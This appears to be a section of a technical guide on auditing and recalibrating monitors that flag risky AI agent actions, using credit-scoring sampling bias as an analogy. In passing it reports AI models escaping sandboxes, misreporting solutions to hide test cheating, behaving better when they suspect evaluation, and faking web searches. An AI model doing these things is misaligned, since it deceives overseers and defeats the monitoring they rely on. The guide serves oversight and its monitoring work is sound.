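A lender learns whether somebody repays only if it grants the loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes how much this matters in different cases. If the lender accepted people by lottery, they would be representative of all applicants. If it decided only on facts in the file, it could compare refused applicants with accepted ones who have similar files, though a strict cut-off may leave no similar ones. Often the decision also depends on something outside the file that is related to repayment. The outcomes are then *missing not at random*, and accepted applicants are a poor guide to refused ones with the same file. The same problem arises when a user cancels an agent's action because it looks odd in a way the log doesn't record.

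*Reject inference* is the attempt to fill in the missing outcomes. *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* (2022) describes a common method, which uses the existing model to estimate each refused applicant's risk, assigns made-up outcomes to match, and retrains the model on all applicants. This mostly feeds the old model's estimates back in as if they were new data. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists alternatives, such as modelling the lender's decision and the borrower's default together. Some of these require assumptions about how good and bad borrowers are distributed.

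Outside data can help more. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used credit records to check whether refused mortgage applicants fell behind on their other debts in the next 24 months. The records showed this for nearly all of them, and refused applicants fell behind more often than accepted ones. But missing a card payment is only a proxy for defaulting on a mortgage.

*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* calls the practical benefit of reject inference questionable. When outcomes are missing not at random, the method relies entirely on expert judgment that nobody can verify.

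*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses data on 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000. Of the accepted loans, 169 ended in default. The overall default rate could therefore be anything from 1.7%, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. Statisticians can narrow such a range with a *shadow variable*, a fact that predicts default but had no influence of its own on the decision. Bücker found no usable shadow variable in this dataset or in a much larger one, and argues that this was inevitable because lenders use any fact that helps them predict default. Agent monitoring has the same problem, because the team has probably already made a rule out of any signal that predicts risky actions.

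### Auditing a random sample

The dependable remedy is to collect some outcomes at random. The online lender Kreditech granted some loans without scoring the applicants, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). Of the 59,593 applications in the data, 39,579 were accepted and 18,047 were refused, so the remaining 1,967 are presumably the unscored loans. This sample includes people the lender would normally refuse because of their scores, which makes it a fair test of a new model, but the lender lost money when they defaulted.

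An agent team can do this much more cheaply because unflagged actions have already run and left records, so an audit takes only a reviewer's time. The upper limit of 3/*n* for a sample without risky actions applies here too. If reviewers check 3,000 random unflagged actions and find no risky ones, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of risky actions among all unflagged actions is below about 0.1%. At $5 a review, that audit costs $15,000.

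| Reviews that find nothing | Upper limit on the rate | Cost | Risky actions that could remain among the 94,032 | Detection could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $1,500 | 940 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $15,000 | 94 | 41% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $150,000 | 9 | 87% |

A clean audit of 3,000 actions rules out a high rate of risky actions but doesn't show that the monitor is good. In the example, the true rate is 0.04%, and a sample of this size would contain no risky actions about a third of the time. Finding one risky action isn't cause for alarm either, because it raises the upper limit only to 0.16%.

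The limit assumes that reviewers recognise every risky action they see. If they miss a fifth, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.125%. A team can measure the miss rate by planting a few known risky actions in the audit queue. It should also draw the sample from many sessions, and audit some automatically blocked actions to find out how many were harmless.

Audits matter even more if the team retrains its monitor. If the monitor learns only from its own flags, its training data leaves out the kinds of risky action it misses. If the team counts unflagged actions as benign, the monitor learns to ignore those kinds of action. Bücker cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) that accuracy can rise over repeated retraining while detection collapses.

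### When the model changes

A new version of the agent's model can immediately make every stated probability wrong. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also describes a fall in this behavior in controlled testing.

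Suppose a team calibrated a monitor at the first rate and then switched models. The odds of misuse fall from 0.64 to 0.032, a factor of 20, so the usual base-rate correction divides the odds of every stated probability by 20. For example, a stated probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, which the correction reduces to 0.2, or a probability of about 17%.

| Stated, calibrated at 39% | Correct at 3.1% |
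|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% |

This is only an illustration. The percentages are shares of test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and they don't measure how often either model does this in real use.

The switch in this example causes needless alarms. A switch in the other direction would be more dangerous, because the monitor might let through an action with a stated risk of 5% when the true risk is about 50%. A point score needs the same adjustment, and on the scale where 10 points double the odds, a factor of 20 is 43 points. The team could overlook this adjustment, because nothing in the total shows that it is needed.

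The correction also assumes that the new model's risky actions trigger the same rules as the old model's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on most of a set of coding tests, and peralice at first thought the few cases the grader flagged were mistakes. On closer reading, peralice found that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. A rule written for blatant cheating would miss this, so the rule's likelihood ratio would fall along with the base rate.

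#### Estimating the new rate in advance

A team can test the new version before it goes live. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and repeated the count after release, giving the grader the same instructions.

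Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. But assuming no change was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than the previous version's rates in only 11 of the 20 categories.

The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for how often a model would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. An error of that size would move every score by about 44 points, as much as the change between the two Mythos versions. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. Such differences are a bigger problem for agents because each tool call depends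 on files and services that may have changed. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other aids, its imitations fooled a model acting as judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable from the real ones.

A forecast like this is good enough to set a provisional constant in the calibration formula. The team should replace that constant as soon as they have labels from live traffic.

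### Can labels from tests stand in for real ones?

Staged tests produce risky actions quickly, but models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

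A model that suspects it is being tested is usually right. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, and the evidence on how its behaviour changes is conflicting. peralice added one line to a test telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from one test environment and a couple of days' work, but it suggests that tests could make a model like Fable 5.2 look safer than it is.

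Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. On long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, all six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong explanation made the results worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so some of the bad behaviour may have come from agents trying to pass a different test from the one they were in.

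*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It also notes that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices became better or worse, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.

A team therefore can't take a base rate from tests, even with a standard discount. Tests are still useful, though. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for that conclusion, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

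Test labels are most useful for estimating how often a rule fires on risky actions. The other rate in the likelihood ratio, how often the rule fires on benign actions, should come from live traffic because test conditions can distort it. For example, if a test designer leaves a password file where the agent will find it, rule A will fire on far more harmless actions than it would in deployment. The estimate for risky actions is also provisional, because an agent that suspects a test may misbehave in different ways. Real incidents should therefore replace staged ones as they come in. Tests modelled on real incidents are a reasonable second choice. OpenAI built some from failures it had observed in a long-running model, and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in production.

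### How each kind of score goes wrong

Point totals tend to grow as a team adds rules, so a given score comes to mean less. For example, if a monitor has ten rules worth 50 points each, every rule fires independently on 2% of benign actions, and the threshold is 100 points, then two hits are enough for a flag and the false-alarm rate is 1.6%. If the team adds ten more rules of the same kind over the next year, the false-alarm rate rises to 6.0%, even though each new rule is sensible on its own and the threshold hasn't changed.

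The reviewers would notice nearly four times as many false alarms, but they couldn't tell from the totals whether there were more rules or the agent had become more dangerous. Scores can also fall unnoticed, such as when somebody renames a folder and a rule stops firing.

Adding a rule doesn't inflate a fitted probability, because the rule has no effect until the team refits the model. The probability becomes inaccurate when the agent, its work or its attackers change, but the team can check it against what reviewers find. If the monitor gives ten actions an 80% chance each of being risky, about eight should be risky. If the true chance has fallen to 17%, reviewers will almost certainly find four or fewer. That result would have a less than 1% chance if the 80% were still right, so ten reviews are enough to expose an error of that size.

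Smaller changes at the bottom of the scale are much harder to detect. If the base rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 actions will contain about six risky ones instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. If nobody samples outcomes, a stale probability is no better than an inflated total, and perhaps worse, because people are more likely to trust a precise-looking percentage.

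A team that has calibrated its point totals can check them in the same way.

### A maintenance schedule

Most of the work depends on having logged the right things from the start. For each action, the log should hold:

- the session, the agent, and the versions of its model and instructions
- the version of the rules, which of them fired, and the data they used, such as the list of known hosts at that moment
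- the total, the stated probability, the threshold and the monitor's response
- what the agent did next, especially after a block
- any reviewer's label, the reason for the review (a flag, a random audit or an incident) and the action's chance of being selected

The last item is easy to forget. Without it, the team can't later combine flagged actions and random ones with the correct weights.

| When | What to do |
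|---|---|
| Every week | Audit about 230 random unflagged actions, which makes 3,000 a quarter, and compare how often each rule fires with earlier weeks |
| Every month | Compare the stated probabilities with the reviewers' labels, and recalibrate if they disagree |
| New model version, new tools or a new type of task | Estimate a provisional constant, review more actions for the first few weeks, then recalibrate on live labels |
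| A rule is new, changed or gone | Rescore a month of old actions to see what moves, then refit the weights |
| After any of these changes, or when costs or staffing change | Reset the threshold |

The monthly check is necessary even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The largest changes, however, tended to come with new models. Reviewers should also keep the same written definition of a risky action, because a stricter definition would raise the measured rate even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

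For the monthly comparison, the team adds up the stated probabilities of the actions it reviewed. If the sum is 40, chance alone will usually put the number of risky actions between about 28 and 52, and the team should recalibrate if the number falls outside that range. The fix depends on the pattern of errors. If only the calibration intercept is off, adjusting it is enough. If the slope is off too, the team should refit both. If the errors are concentrated on actions that trigger one rule, recalibrating won't help, and the team has to refit the weights.

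Correcting the constant takes less data than refitting the weights. Ten risky actions are enough to set the constant to within a factor of about two, so a team whose agents take many actions can correct it soon after a new version arrives. Refitting 20 rules takes at least 100 risky actions, and preferably several hundred, so a team may have to rely on the old weights for months.

How to reset the threshold depends on how the team chose it. If the team weighed the harm of missed risky actions against the harm of false alarms, the threshold stays at the same probability and only the corresponding point total changes. If the team based it on how many actions reviewers can check, it needs a new cut-off whenever traffic or the score changes. If the team set a limit on false alarms, it needs a fresh sample of benign actions from the new version, since the old sample no longer resembles the actions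 the monitor will score.

It also helps to keep the old score running silently for a few weeks after any change to the rules or weights. If flags double under the new score but stay level under the old one, the scoring change caused the increase. If they double under both, the agent or its work has probably changed, and the team should find out why before raising the threshold.
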